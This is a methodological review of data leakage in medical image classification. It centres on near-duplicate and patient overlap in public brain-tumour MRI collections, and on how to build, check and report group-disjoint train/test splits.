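Splitting data by slice, which Yagis and colleagues criticised in 2021, also continues in work on the stages of Alzheimer's. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* tabulates earlier research, including nine studies that sort MRI scans into four stages. All nine split by slice, and none mentions controlling for leakage. The table is a selection of representative studies, so it cannot show how common the practice is across the field.

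*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* is much more favourable, rating 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies as having a low risk of leakage and finding that nearly all describe their training, validation and test sets. The reviews cover different fields and apply different standards, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hashim and colleagues required explicit confirmation that patients did not overlap. The brain-imaging review judged overall risk from the procedures each study reported, and acknowledges that unclear preprocessing and cross-validation make less obvious leakage hard to rule out.

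Some image collections lack the information needed to split images by patient. OCT-C8 contains 24,000 retinal scans in eight classes, already divided into training, validation and test sets. *A two-stage deep learning framework with progressive feature fusion and attention mechanisms*, which uses the collection, notes that the public release contains no patient identifiers, so users cannot check whether patients in the test set also appear in the training set.

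## Brain-tumour MRI: heavy duplication and a score that barely moves

Researchers who train networks to recognise brain tumours mostly use a few public collections of MRI slices. These collections share images with each other, and their training sets share images with their test sets. In the most popular one, at least 29% of the test images have a near-duplicate in training. Removing those images from the test set hardly changes the scores, but scores fall by three to five points when researchers retrain the networks with all of a patient's slices on one side of the split.

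### Collections made from one another

Most of the tumour images come from a single dataset of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, which Cheng and colleagues published on Figshare, a site for sharing research data. Each slice shows a glioma, a meningioma or a pituitary tumour, and comes with a patient number and a hand-drawn outline of the tumour. SARTAJ, a collection of 3,264 images on the data-sharing site Kaggle, contains many of these slices and has a fourth class of scans without a tumour. Navoneel, also on Kaggle, has 253 images, labelled tumour or no tumour.

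Masoud Nickparvar merged three collections, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H, into the set that most studies now use. The February 2026 release has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, divided equally among SARTAJ's four classes. Nickparvar announced it as free of duplicates and of overlap between training and test images. Vangala and colleagues give the total as 7,023, the size of an earlier release, but the split they audited matches the February 2026 release.

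*DUET-Net* uses image-level cross-validation because its copy of the Figshare slices had lost the patient IDs, although the original dataset comes with five ready-made folds in which no patient appears in more than one fold.

Vangala and colleagues compared the collections using file hashes and the correlation threshold of 0.98 described earlier:

| Images from | Searched for in | Byte-identical | Near-duplicate or identical |
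|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar test set | Nickparvar training set | 0% | 28.8% |
| SARTAJ test set | SARTAJ training set | 22.3% | 65.7% |
| All of SARTAJ | All of Nickparvar | 81.8% | 82.9% |
| All of Navoneel | All of Nickparvar | 26.1% | 48.6% |
| All of Navoneel | All of SARTAJ | 0% | 38.7% |

Researchers often train a network on one of these collections, test it on another, and report the result as external validation. When a network is trained on Nickparvar and tested on SARTAJ, about four in five test images come from the training collection. Removing the overlap leaves 559 usable images in SARTAJ and 130 in Navoneel.

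Datasets with different stated origins can also share images. The publishers of BDNeuro-MRI describe its 5,941 scans as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found that about 72% of them were near-duplicates of images in Nickparvar.

### Why the audits disagree on the number of copies

Asare found near-duplicates in training for 35.6% of Nickparvar's test images, more than the 28.8% that Vangala and colleagues had reported. A third team, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, searched twice and arrived at far higher figures:

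| Search | Maximum pHash distance | Minimum correlation | Orientations compared | Leaked test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vangala and colleagues | – | 0.98 | As stored | 460 (28.8%) |
| Asare | 6 bits | 0.95 | As stored | 569 (35.6%) |
| Duong and colleagues, first search | 8 bits | 0.95 | As stored | 757 (47.3%) |
| Duong and colleagues, second search | 8 bits | 0.95 | All eight | 1,269 (79.3%) |

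Asare's count is higher than Vangala and colleagues' mainly because a correlation cutoff of 0.95 allows more difference between two images. The additional pHash condition lowers the count by rejecting some pairs that correlate well. Asare's copy of the collection also had 16 more training images, which can hardly explain 109 more leaked test images. Both counts by Duong and colleagues include about a hundred test images whose file names mark them as artificially altered. The team matched these to their originals separately.

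Checking for flips and rotations makes the largest difference to how many duplicates a search finds. The Nickparvar dataset contains 1,755 of the Figshare slices two to five times each, typically once as a mirrored grey image and once unmirrored in a colour format. A search that compares images only as stored misses most of these pairs. When images are compared in all eight orientations, every one of the 400 no-tumour test images has a copy in the training set.

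Duong and colleagues checked 130 of the accepted pairs by inspection, and all of them showed either the same image or another slice from the same examination. The 79% therefore includes some neighbouring slices that are not strictly copies.

Checks for exact duplicates can miss leakage in brain-tumour MRI datasets. Vangala and colleagues found no identical files in Nickparvar's training and test sets, but Duong and colleagues compared decoded pixels and found 114 test images identical to a training image. *SERA-Net* reports no exact duplicates in a merged set of brain scans, but two perceptual hashes flagged a sizeable share of the test images. The paper treats many of those flags as doubtful because brain scans look alike, which is reasonable given the false alarms on chest X-rays. The two checks therefore don't show how much leakage there is.

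Matching images to the Figshare originals can recover their patient numbers. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the test images this way, and 192 of them (95.5%) came from patients with other slices in training. Duong and colleagues traced 917 by allowing for flips and rotations, and all but two shared a patient with the training set. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images have neither a detected copy nor a known patient in training.

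### Nine networks without the leaked images

Vangala and colleagues trained nine network designs on Nickparvar's training set, with three seeds each. They scored every network on the full test set, on the 1,140 images left after removing the 460 leaked ones, and on the 559 SARTAJ images that had no match in Nickparvar. Their measure was balanced accuracy, which gives the four classes equal weight. The results are in per cent:

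| Network | Full test set | Without the 460 images | Change | Remaining SARTAJ images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network built for the study | 58.9 | 62.2 | +3.3 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.2 | 88.2 | +2.0 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 89.4 | +2.0 | 83.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.9 | 93.2 | +0.3 | 91.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.2 | 94.4 | +0.2 | 89.3 |
| VGG-16 | 94.5 | 94.6 | +0.1 | 93.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.8 | 94.9 | +0.1 | 90.3 |
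| Swin-T | 94.8 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 93.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 89.1 |

Scores rose by 0.9 points on average, whereas the usual account of leakage predicts a fall. The six best networks could not have fallen much, because a network that scores 95% overall must be right on about 93% of the images that weren't leaked, even if it gets every leaked one right. By the same calculation, ResNet-50 could have lost five points, but it gained two.

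Vangala and colleagues offer three explanations. The leaked images may be no easier than the rest, and perhaps harder, since the weakest networks improved most without them. The networks may not have memorised individual scans, because they trained for only 12 passes through the data, with random crops, flips and brightness changes applied to each image. Or the task may be so easy, for reasons unrelated to copies, that memorising a scan adds nothing.

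To separate memorisation from difficulty, they tried a control with CLIP and BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images and captions. Neither network had trained on these collections, so neither could have memorised the leaked scans from them, and any gap between their accuracy on leaked and on other images should reflect difficulty alone. Subtracting that gap from the gap for a network trained on the collections would leave the effect of memorisation.

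The two controls gave opposite results. In telling tumour from no tumour, BiomedCLIP was more accurate on the leaked images (89.1%) than on the others (85.6%), while CLIP was less accurate on the leaked images (86.5%) than on the others (96.6%). Vangala and colleagues reported the attempt as a failure instead of choosing the control that suited them.

A difference in class mix could produce such a contradiction. Duong and colleagues' first search flagged 374 of the 400 no-tumour test images. If the 460 leaked images also include most of the no-tumour scans, a network biased towards predicting "tumour" will do badly on them and well on the rest, regardless of how hard the individual images are.

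Vangala and colleagues then estimated which parts of each image had influenced the trained networks. About 29% of the influence came from outside the brain on leaked images, compared with 28% on the others. They take this as evidence against memorisation, reasoning that a network can recognise a memorised scan without using the anatomy. This evidence is weak because a network could equally well recognise a scan from the brain itself.

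The remaining 1,140 images are counted as clean in all of these comparisons, but Duong and colleagues' second count found that at least 809 of them still have a copy in the training set, usually flipped or rotated. The networks were trained with random horizontal flips, so a mirrored copy would have been nearly as useful to them as an unmirrored one.

### The original scans, with patients kept apart

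Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, re-examined the 3,064 Figshare slices, which still have their patient numbers. They found no exact duplicates. When they searched for near-duplicates, the most similar pair from different patients had a correlation of 0.93 at full resolution. They could therefore study the effect of patient overlap almost on its own.

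They trained four networks in five-fold cross-validation, first with each patient confined to one fold and then with the slices assigned to folds at random. Each fold had the same number of slices of each tumour type in both versions. Under the random assignment, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fold. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with 95% intervals that they computed by resampling whole patients:

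| Network | Patients kept apart | Split by image | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5 | 97.1 | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.7) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.6 | 97.7 | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) |

Splitting by image cut ResNet-50's error rate from 6.1% to 1.8%. As with the Alzheimer's scans, recognising the patient is enough to predict the label. The gap is much smaller than it was for Alzheimer's because these networks also do well on new patients.

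Overlap also made the networks' confidence look more trustworthy. The average gap between ResNet-50's confidence and its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points when the data were split by patient and 0.3 points when they were split by image.

The difference in accuracy between splitting by image and splitting by patient persisted when ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were retrained with new splits and seeds, ranging from 3.1 to 4.7 points. In the first run, ResNet-50 scored higher than DenseNet-121 when the data were split by image and lower when they were split by patient. This reversal did not recur in the repeats, and the two models' scores were too close to rank them anyway.

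Some patient IDs differ only in a final letter and might belong to the same person. If so, the stricter split still leaks a little between training and test sets, and the true gap is larger. Leaving out the 734 slices most affected raised ResNet-50's gap to 5.0 points, but all of them were gliomas, so this also changed the mix of tumours.

### Adding other slices of the test patients

Reassigning slices to folds changes both the training and test images, so Li and Oluwadare ran a second experiment with fixed test slices. They took two of the patient-disjoint folds and trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on two kinds of training set. One included other slices of the test patients, and the other had the same number of slices, with the same tumour types, from other patients.

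When all eligible test patients had slices in training, ResNet-50 gained 5.9 points in one fold (95% interval 2.6 to 10.4) and 0.2 in the other (−1.3 to 1.5). DenseNet-121 gained 4.5 points (0.7 to 9.3) and 1.9 (−0.2 to 4.4). The four gains average 3.1 points, similar to the gaps in the main comparison, but only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

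If overlap causes the gain, exposing more patients should raise the overall score. Li and Oluwadare repeated the experiment with a quarter, half and three quarters of the patients exposed. All 16 estimated gains on the exposed patients were positive, but these estimates are not independent of each other. The gains showed no steady trend as the share of exposed patients rose. This is only weak evidence against an effect of overlap, because gains on exposed patients need not grow with the number of other patients exposed.

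Even a clear gain would not have shown what the networks recognise, because slices from one patient share the anatomy, the tumour's position, the scanner and its settings. Li and Oluwadare blanked out parts of the test images and found a balanced accuracy of 80–93% when the tumour was hidden and 36–48% when only the tumour was visible. These scores are hard to interpret because the networks had never trained on images with blanked regions. The exact cause matters less for estimating accuracy on new patients, because both the anatomy and the examination change with each new patient.

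### Rescoring and retraining

Vangala and colleagues found no loss, while Li and Oluwadare found a loss of three to five points, because only Li and Oluwadare retrained their networks. Vangala and colleagues dropped some test images but kept their trained networks, which had still trained on other slices from many of the remaining patients. Li and Oluwadare trained new networks without any slices from the test patients, and they point out this difference themselves.

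Rescoring compares test images that have a copy in training with those that do not. The score will barely change if those without a copy have related images in training that help almost as much, such as other slices from the same patient. Results from Duong and colleagues show this on Nickparvar's official split. When a test image had a copy in training, their fine-tuned networks were right 98.1–99.6% of the time. When its only link to the training set was a shared patient, they were right 97.0–98.6% of the time, only about one percentage point less.

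Duong and colleagues also retrained models on Nickparvar, running five-fold cross-validation twice. The first run kept each set of duplicates from their first search in the same fold. The second also kept flipped and rotated copies together, along with all images of each known patient. This stricter grouping lowered the accuracy of pretrained networks fine-tuned on the scans by 3.3 to 3.6 points. Simpler classifiers, which used fixed features from networks trained on photographs, lost 3.3 to 7.8 points.

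Accuracy fell on the images where leakage would have inflated it. The fine-tuned networks lost 3.7 to 4.0 points on images that had a copy in training under the looser grouping, and 3.5 to 4.6 on images that shared only a patient with the training set. On the 750 images with neither, the changes were small and could be due to chance. This is stronger evidence of leakage than the overall fall, because a generally worse training set should have lowered accuracy on those 750 images too.

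In an earlier version of the work, Duong and colleagues estimated the effect of leakage at less than half a point by comparing leaked with clean images on the official split, much as rescoring does. They now call that estimate wrong, because their search had missed most of the copies and the two groups of images came from different sources.

The team tested whether a simulated quantum circuit improves a tumour classifier. With fixed features, the circuit was 4.4 points worse than an ordinary layer of the same width under the looser grouping and 6.0 points worse under the stricter one, so the looser grouping also understated the difference between the designs.

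### A clean subset with unusual gliomas

Asare also rescored, but found a clear drop. Six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on Nickparvar's full test set, and between 90.3% and 91.7% on the 773 test images that had no detected near-duplicate in the training set and came from no patient known to be in it. By these figures, the networks classified 98.4–99.5% of the other 827 images correctly.

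Most of that drop probably comes from a small group of gliomas. Duong and colleagues traced 76 of the test gliomas to SARTAJ, which supplied none of the training gliomas. These 76 are among the images that Nickparvar described as replaced because of labelling problems, so some may also be mislabelled. They include 74 of the 87 test images with no link to the training set, and Duong and colleagues' fine-tuned networks classified only 29.5–37.2% of those 87 correctly.

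That amounts to 55 to 61 errors. Asare's networks made between 64 and 75 errors on the whole clean subset. If the same 87 images were equally hard for them, they classified at least 97% of the remaining 686 correctly, close to their accuracy on the leaked images. In that case, an unfamiliar source and doubtful labels explain more of the four-point drop than copies do. Asare also reports ordinary accuracy. Unlike balanced accuracy, it falls if gliomas, the hardest class, make up a larger share of the remaining images.

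The 773 images are not fully clean either, because Asare did not search for flipped or rotated copies. The only fully clean subset has 87 images, mostly from one unusual group, so no subset of the official test set can give a fair score for new patients.

The official test set was also of little use for choosing between the six networks, because none of the 15 pairwise differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. On the 1,675 BDNeuro-MRI images that matched nothing in Nickparvar, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 differences were significant. MedSigLIP did worst on these images, although it had done best on Asare's validation images.

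### Recognising the source instead of the tumour

Merging the collections also linked image source to label, which is a separate problem from duplication. Nickparvar's no-tumour images come almost entirely from a different source than its tumour images, so anything that reveals the source also predicts the label.

Vangala and colleagues measured this with a classifier that received only properties of the image file, such as its size, width and height, colour format and JPEG compression settings. After training on Nickparvar's training files, it separated tumour from no tumour in the test set with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. On the same task, ResNet-18 scored 0.965, ResNet-50 scored 0.967, and the best network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.989. With four classes, where guessing gives 0.25, the file-property classifier scored 0.652.

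The networks receive only pixels, resized to a fixed grid, so they cannot have used the file properties directly. But scans from different sources also differ in sharpness, framing and brightness, and those differences remain after resizing. Adding simple brightness statistics raised the file-based classifier's score to 0.966 with two classes and 0.830 with four. A network's high score on the two-class task could therefore come from the tumour, from traces of the source or from both.

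The chest X-rays used as a control in the search for copies show how much this depends on the split. The same kind of classifier scored 0.992 in cross-validation within their training set, but 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than guessing. The file properties predicted the diagnosis only within the X-ray training set, whereas in Nickparvar they predict it in both the training and test sets.

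Duong and colleagues confirmed the problem with a classifier that used even less information. Given only image size, proportions and colour format, it distinguished tumour from no tumour with 91.8% accuracy, where always answering "tumour" would give 75%. Most tumour images are 512 by 512 pixels, the size used in Figshare, while about 99% of the no-tumour images have other dimensions. Keeping each patient's images and all copies of an image on the same side of the split did not lower the classifier's accuracy, which was then 93.0%.

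They also covered the tumours in Figshare images with patches matching the typical brightness of the rest of the head. Their simpler classifiers still almost never labelled these scans tumour-free, and their accuracy in identifying the tumour type fell by at most 3.6 points. The patches leave the tumour's position and outline visible, which helps identify the type, but the classifiers could evidently label a scan as having a tumour without the tumour's texture.

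Asare's fine-tuned networks, by contrast, relied mainly on the brain itself. Their scores dropped by at most 1.3 points when Asare blacked out everything outside the brain, and fell to 26–40% when only the background remained. But the brain region's contrast and sharpness also depend on the image's source. A simple classifier using the networks' embeddings correctly identified whether a tumour image came from Figshare or SARTAJ 82–86% of the time, compared with 71% for always naming the more common source.

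Dependence on the source is clearest when classifiers are tested on images from a different source. Duong and colleagues trained their simpler classifiers to name the tumour type using only Figshare images. On new Figshare patients, most of these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. On 382 SARTAJ tumour images with no link to Figshare, they were right 36–39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

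## How to build and report a split without shared copies

How to split a collection depends on what will be new when people use the classifier. If only the image will be new, as for a program that sorts photographs from the web, only copies have to stay together. If the patient will be new, all of a patient's images have to stay together. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, add two more cases. A program that follows one patient's illness may train on that patient's earlier records, so the split should be by date. A program meant for other hospitals needs a split by hospital. When smaller units nest within larger ones, as slides do within patients, grouping by the larger unit also keeps the smaller ones together.

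Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, call this choice the unit of independence. It determines whether a test score measures performance on unseen patients or only on unseen samples.

### Finding pairs and checking them

A search for copies should compare the images as the classifier receives them, after any decoding, conversion and resizing, because those steps can turn different files into the same image. On a large collection, a quick comparison usually finds candidate pairs, and a slower one then rejects the false matches.

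Asare began with the 8,922 pairs of brain scans whose pHashes differed by at most 6 bits. Half had a correlation above 0.978, but one in twenty fell below 0.705, far too low for copies. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.95 left 5,786 pairs, ten of which had conflicting labels. Such pairs are worth inspecting by eye, because the match or one of the labels may be wrong.

The quick comparison can use loose thresholds, because the slower one removes false matches but cannot recover copies that the quick one missed. Li and Oluwadare accepted any pair with a thumbnail correlation of at least 0.90 or a pHash distance of at most 10, then compared the resulting 33,432 pairs, out of about 4.69 million, at full resolution. They did not measure how many copies the quick comparison missed, but suggest testing it on images altered in known ways. Such a test should include flips and rotations, which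 hid most of the copies in the Nickparvar collection.

### A worked split of twelve scans

Suppose a collection has twelve brain scans. A to F show a tumour and G to L do not. A search with Asare's two limits and a comparison of patient numbers give these results:

| Pair | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | pHash distance 2, correlation 0.99 | Join |
| B–C | pHash distance 5, correlation 0.97 | Join |
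| D–E | Same patient number | Join |
| G–H | pHash distance 3, correlation 0.98 | Join |
| I–J | pHash distance 2, correlation 0.99 | Join |
| C–G | pHash distance 6, correlation 0.71 | Keep apart |
| H–I | pHash distance 5, correlation 0.74 | Keep apart |
| E–J | pHash distance 6, correlation 0.68 | Keep apart |

Larson and Leach next turned the pairs into groups using union-find, a standard method. Every image starts in its own group, and the program goes through the accepted pairs, joining the groups that contain the two images. A and C end up together even though their pHashes differ by 7 bits, because each is paired with B. The result is the groups ABC, DE, GH and IJ, with F, K and L on their own.

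Now divide the scans into two folds with three scans of each class in each. The first row below ignores the groups, and the second keeps them whole:

| Split | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Scans tested with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A, C, D, G, I, K | B, E, F, H, J, L | 9 of 12 |
| Group-disjoint | A, B, C, I, J, K | D, E, F, G, H, L | 0 of 12 |

The random split in the table is as bad as possible, since every scan that shares a group with another is tested with a scan from that group in the training set. On average, a random shuffle does this to 6.3 of the twelve scans. Only eight of the 400 ways to put three scans of each class into fold 1 keep every group whole, so shuffling is not a reliable substitute for splitting by group.

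### Chaining

Without the correlation check, the program would have accepted all eight pairs. C–G would then have joined ABC to GH, H–I would have added IJ, and E–J would have added DE, putting nine of the twelve scans in one group, too many for a fold of six.

Asare encountered this problem, called chaining, in a preliminary analysis that grouped brain scans by pHash alone. False matches linked 1,500 of the 5,616 training images into a single group and left only 180 images for validation. That group was larger than one fifth of the collection, about 1,120 images, so five equal folds were impossible without splitting it. Adding the correlation check and merging in patient numbers produced 2,904 groups, the largest with 64 images, and a validation set of 1,093 images.

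A chain of close matches can join unrelated images. With a limit of 6 bits, two images six links apart can differ by 36 bits, more than the average of 32 between unrelated hashes. If false matches fell at random, a giant group would form once images had more than one each on average, a standard result for random networks. For 5,616 images, that is a false-match rate of only about one pair in 5,600. Among the chest X-rays, dHash falsely matched roughly one pair in 2,000. Real false matches concentrate among similar pictures, so the calculation is only a guide.

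Chaining unbalances the folds, but it does not cause leakage, because a group that is too large still stays on one side of the split. It does more harm if the next step keeps only one image per group. Asare would have thrown away 1,499 images that way, many of them distinct.

### Assigning whole groups to folds

Balancing the classes while keeping groups whole is a packing problem, which the usual tool, scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold*, solves approximately. It sorts the groups so that large ones dominated by one class come first, then puts each group into the fold where it leaves the classes most evenly spread across the folds. In the example, ABC goes to fold 1, so DE and then F go to fold 2. The two pairs without a tumour go to different folds, as do K and L. The result is the group-disjoint split in the table.

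Perfect balance is often impossible. An example in the software's documentation divides 17 samples in eight groups into three folds. The rarer class has six samples, but three of them share a group, so the folds get three, two and one. The method can also miss a perfect balance that exists, because it never moves a group after placing it. According to the scikit-learn manual, the simpler GroupKFold works better when all groups have a similar mix of classes. The library's most familiar function, train_test_split, cannot take groups into account.

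A last check confirms that no group has members on both sides of the split. In *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer*, El Jiani, Banou and colleagues (2026) built this check into their program, which stops if any patient appears in both the training and the test set. The check is quick and catches programming errors, but it only compares group numbers, so it cannot detect related images that were placed in different groups. Asare's training and validation sets passed the same check, but only 1,815 of the 5,616 images had a patient number, and the search for copies had not covered flips or rotations. Running a different duplicate detector across the finished split is a stronger test.

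### What to do only after the split

Augmentation has to come after the images are split into folds. If someone makes ten altered versions of every image and then shuffles them into folds, almost every test image will have another version of the same original in the training set. Augmenting only the training images avoids this.

Any step that learns from the data, even computing an average brightness, also belongs inside the training folds. A scikit-learn demonstration uses 200 samples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label from two classes. Choosing the 25 measurements that best match the labels using all 200 samples before splitting gives 76% accuracy on the test set. Splitting first and choosing the measurements using only the training samples gives 50%, the accuracy expected from random labels. Grouping would not have helped, because no sample has a copy or relative.

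El Jiani and colleagues followed this rule in a study that sorted 88 breast tumours into two subtypes from MRI scans. They filled in missing values and selected measurements within each training fold. They also averaged the predictions over each patient's slices (about 28) so that patients counted equally. They measured performance by AUC, the ranking score used in the study of paired eyes. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

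But they also used the test labels to flip any AUC below 0.5, so 0.4 would become 0.6. Only 16 patients had the rarer subtype, so each test fold had about three of them and 14 others, and chance alone can move the AUC a lot in either direction. If they flipped the AUCs fold by fold, a classifier that guesses would average about 0.65. Averaged over 14 combinations of methods, the study's AUCs were 0.63 for single slices and 0.68 for whole volumes. These averages are therefore little evidence that the methods work, even though no patient was in both the training and test sets of any fold.

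The validation set, used to choose settings or decide when to stop training, needs the same separation from the training set. It also should not come from the test set. Asare combined six networks with a small model that weighs their answers. When the small model was fitted on validation images, the combination scored 95.75%, about the same as the best single network. When it was fitted on four fifths of the test set and scored on the remaining fifth, in rotation, the combination reached 97.50%, even though no known patient or group of detected copies was split between the two parts. The small model had adapted to the test folder's particular mix of sources, which a user's images would not share.

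### One image per group, or all of them

Once copies are in groups, a researcher can keep one image from each group or keep them all on the same side of the split. This choice applies only to copies, since two slices from one patient are different pictures and both are worth keeping. In the example, reducing each set of copies to one image leaves eight scans: A, D, E, F, G, I, K and L.

Larson and Leach found that keeping one image per group removes 32% of Malimg, 34% of AndroDex, 39% of Virus-MNIST and 58% of MaleVis. Their experiments showed that removing these images from the training set has little effect on accuracy, and training on fewer images is faster.

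Keeping every copy in the test set gives repeated images more weight in the score. Such weighting suits a virus scanner that will receive the same programs repeatedly, if they recur in the test set about as often as users submit them. To measure how well a classifier handles distinct images, it is better to keep one image from each group of near-duplicates. A compromise is to keep all the images and average the results within each group before averaging across groups.

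Keeping only one copy of each image also hides any disagreement between the copies' labels, as with the ImageNet photographs that appear in two classes. Whoever builds the split should resolve these conflicts, or at least count them, before deleting the copies.

### Repairing a published split

Published collections often come with a fixed test set. Users can then remove related images from either the test set or the training set. Suppose the random split above were official, with fold 2 as the test set. Removing every test scan with a relative in training would leave only F and L to test on, while removing the relatives from training would leave only K to train on. Splitting the scans again by group would keep all twelve.

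Cleaning the test set needs no retraining, so it works for networks that somebody else trained, but the remaining images may be few or unusual, as happened with the Nickparvar collection. Cleaning the training set keeps the test set intact, so all networks are still tested on the same images, but each one needs retraining. Removing redundant copies from the training set does little harm, while removing all other slices of the test patients also removes distinct images.

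Asare kept the official test set to allow comparison with other studies, and reported accuracy on both the full set and its clean subset. This is reasonable when comparison with earlier work matters, but making a new split and retraining gives a more reliable estimate of accuracy on new patients.

### What malware families allow

When the task is to name a program's family, every family needs images in both the training and test sets. Larson and Leach therefore split each family between the two sets but kept each group of near-duplicates together, so their clean scores measure how well a classifier recognises new variants of known families.

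Merging near-duplicates into groups has to come before dividing the images by family. In Malimg, one such group contains 800 images labelled Yuner.A and 106 labelled Autorun.K. A program that looked for copies only within each family would miss the matches between these two families and could put near-identical images in both the training and test sets.

When the task is only to detect whether a program is malicious, whole malware families can be held out for testing, and they should be if the detector will face families that did not exist when it was trained. The harmless programs still need to be grouped, at least to keep copies on the same side of the split. Larson and Leach grouped only near-duplicates on AndroDex, where the task is to separate malicious from harmless apps, so their score without shared copies does not measure detection of unknown families.

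Family names are not always a safe basis for such a split. In MaleX, five families each appear under two names that differ only in a suffix, and 17 of the 100 family names are generic verdicts such as Win32:Trojan-gen. Holding out one name could leave the same family in the training set under another. Merging the family names with the near-duplicate groups would catch some of these cases.

### Is a group-disjoint test too pessimistic?

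Five-fold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the patients, while the finished classifier may train on all of them. A group-disjoint score can therefore be too low, especially when there are few patients. The best-known debate about this concerns data from phones and other sensors, but the same reasoning applies to images.

Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 10,299 short phone recordings of 30 people. They first used record-wise cross-validation, which assigns individual recordings to folds at random, as an image-level split does with images. The error was about 2% whether they used two people or all 30. In subject-wise cross-validation, which keeps all of a person's recordings in the same fold, the error was 27% with two people, one for training and one for testing. With all 30 people, it fell to 9% using two folds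 and about 7% using 30 folds.

They also simulated patients and healthy people, and tested the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. Of 62 published studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 used record-wise cross-validation. Among the studies that reported an error, the median was 5.6% for record-wise studies and 13.0% for subject-wise ones, though the studies had different tasks.

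Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) debated this advice in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Max Little, a reviewer of the original paper, argued that one person's records can resemble each other without depending on each other. He argued that in such cases a random shuffle draws the training and test sets from the same distribution, whereas holding out a person makes the distributions differ, so the score no longer estimates the right error. In speech recordings he examined, one measurement's distribution differed between each held-out person and the rest, while successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated.

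Little also argued that removing a person from the training data may remove a pattern the classifier needs, and that the underlying problem is the classifier's reliance on identity. Changing the test does not correct that problem or reveal others. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can score well by detecting age, even on new people. Little suggested running both kinds of cross-validation and treating a large gap between their scores as a sign that something needs fixing.

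Saeb's team replied that a diagnostic program has to be tested on new patients because it will be used on new patients. With record-wise cross-validation on a small group, they wrote, a program could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They accepted that even subject-wise scores can be too high, because developers adjust their methods after seeing the results. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, took a middle position, arguing that the intended use should decide the split but that no split removes a misleading pattern from the data. Varoquaux also advised against leave-one-out and recommended test sets of 10–20% of the data.

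Saeb's team is right on the main point. Little's argument holds for new records from the same people, but a classifier used on new patients will face the difference between one person and the rest every time, so that difference is not an artefact of the split. Little's other objections stand. In the phone data, the error fell as more people were added to training, which supports the objection about missing patterns. In the brain-tumour scans, grouping did not stop a classifier from detecting tumours by image size and format alone, which supports the objection about age.

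*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs*, a study with three blood samples from each of 24 animals, recommends running both methods as the best practice, because one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it. The range between the two scores can be too wide to be useful, and its midpoint is not a meaningful estimate. For the brain scans with random labels, the two scores were 94.8% and 51.1%, and the true accuracy was 50%. A better way to check for underestimation is to train on increasing numbers of groups and see whether accuracy is still rising. Using ten folds instead of five also helps, because each model trains on more data, with no added leakage as long as groups are kept whole.

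### What to report

A paper should state what it treated as a group, how it found copies, and what share of test images had a copy in the training set, with exact and near-duplicates counted separately. The number of near-duplicates depends on the threshold, so the paper should report it at several thresholds. Vangala and colleagues used five, from 0.90 to 0.995. The paper should also list the image alterations the search covered and report patient overlap separately, because a search for copies misses most of it.

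If the test set contains leaked images, a paper should report accuracy separately for leaked and clean images, along with the number of images and the mix of classes in each group. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a gap in accuracy comes from the copies or from a small, unusual group of images.

Uncertainty should be computed over groups. Li and Oluwadare did this with a bootstrap, resampling patients at random with replacement while keeping the number of patients with each tumour type fixed. They included all of a patient's slices each time that patient was drawn. They recalculated the score for each of 5,000 resamples and took the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Using the same resamples for two networks gives an interval for the difference between their scores. These intervals don't include the variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating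 the training.

Asare resampled single images instead, which gave an interval of 94.5% to 96.6% for the best network. The 1,600 test images form only 1,210 groups. If the network always classified the images in a group either all correctly or all incorrectly, the interval should be at least 15% wider. The spread of scores between folds can't replace this interval, because balancing the classes across folds can make the spread artificially small, according to the scikit-learn manual.

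A baseline that ignores the image content, such as the file-property classifier for the brain-tumour scans, should be tested on the same split, because grouping may not remove the clues it uses. For malware, Larson and Leach recommend a classifier trained on measurements of the program itself, to show whether converting the program to an image improves classification.

Publishing the group and fold of every image lets other researchers check the split. They can add links between near-duplicates that the first search missed, merge the affected groups and score the same networks again.
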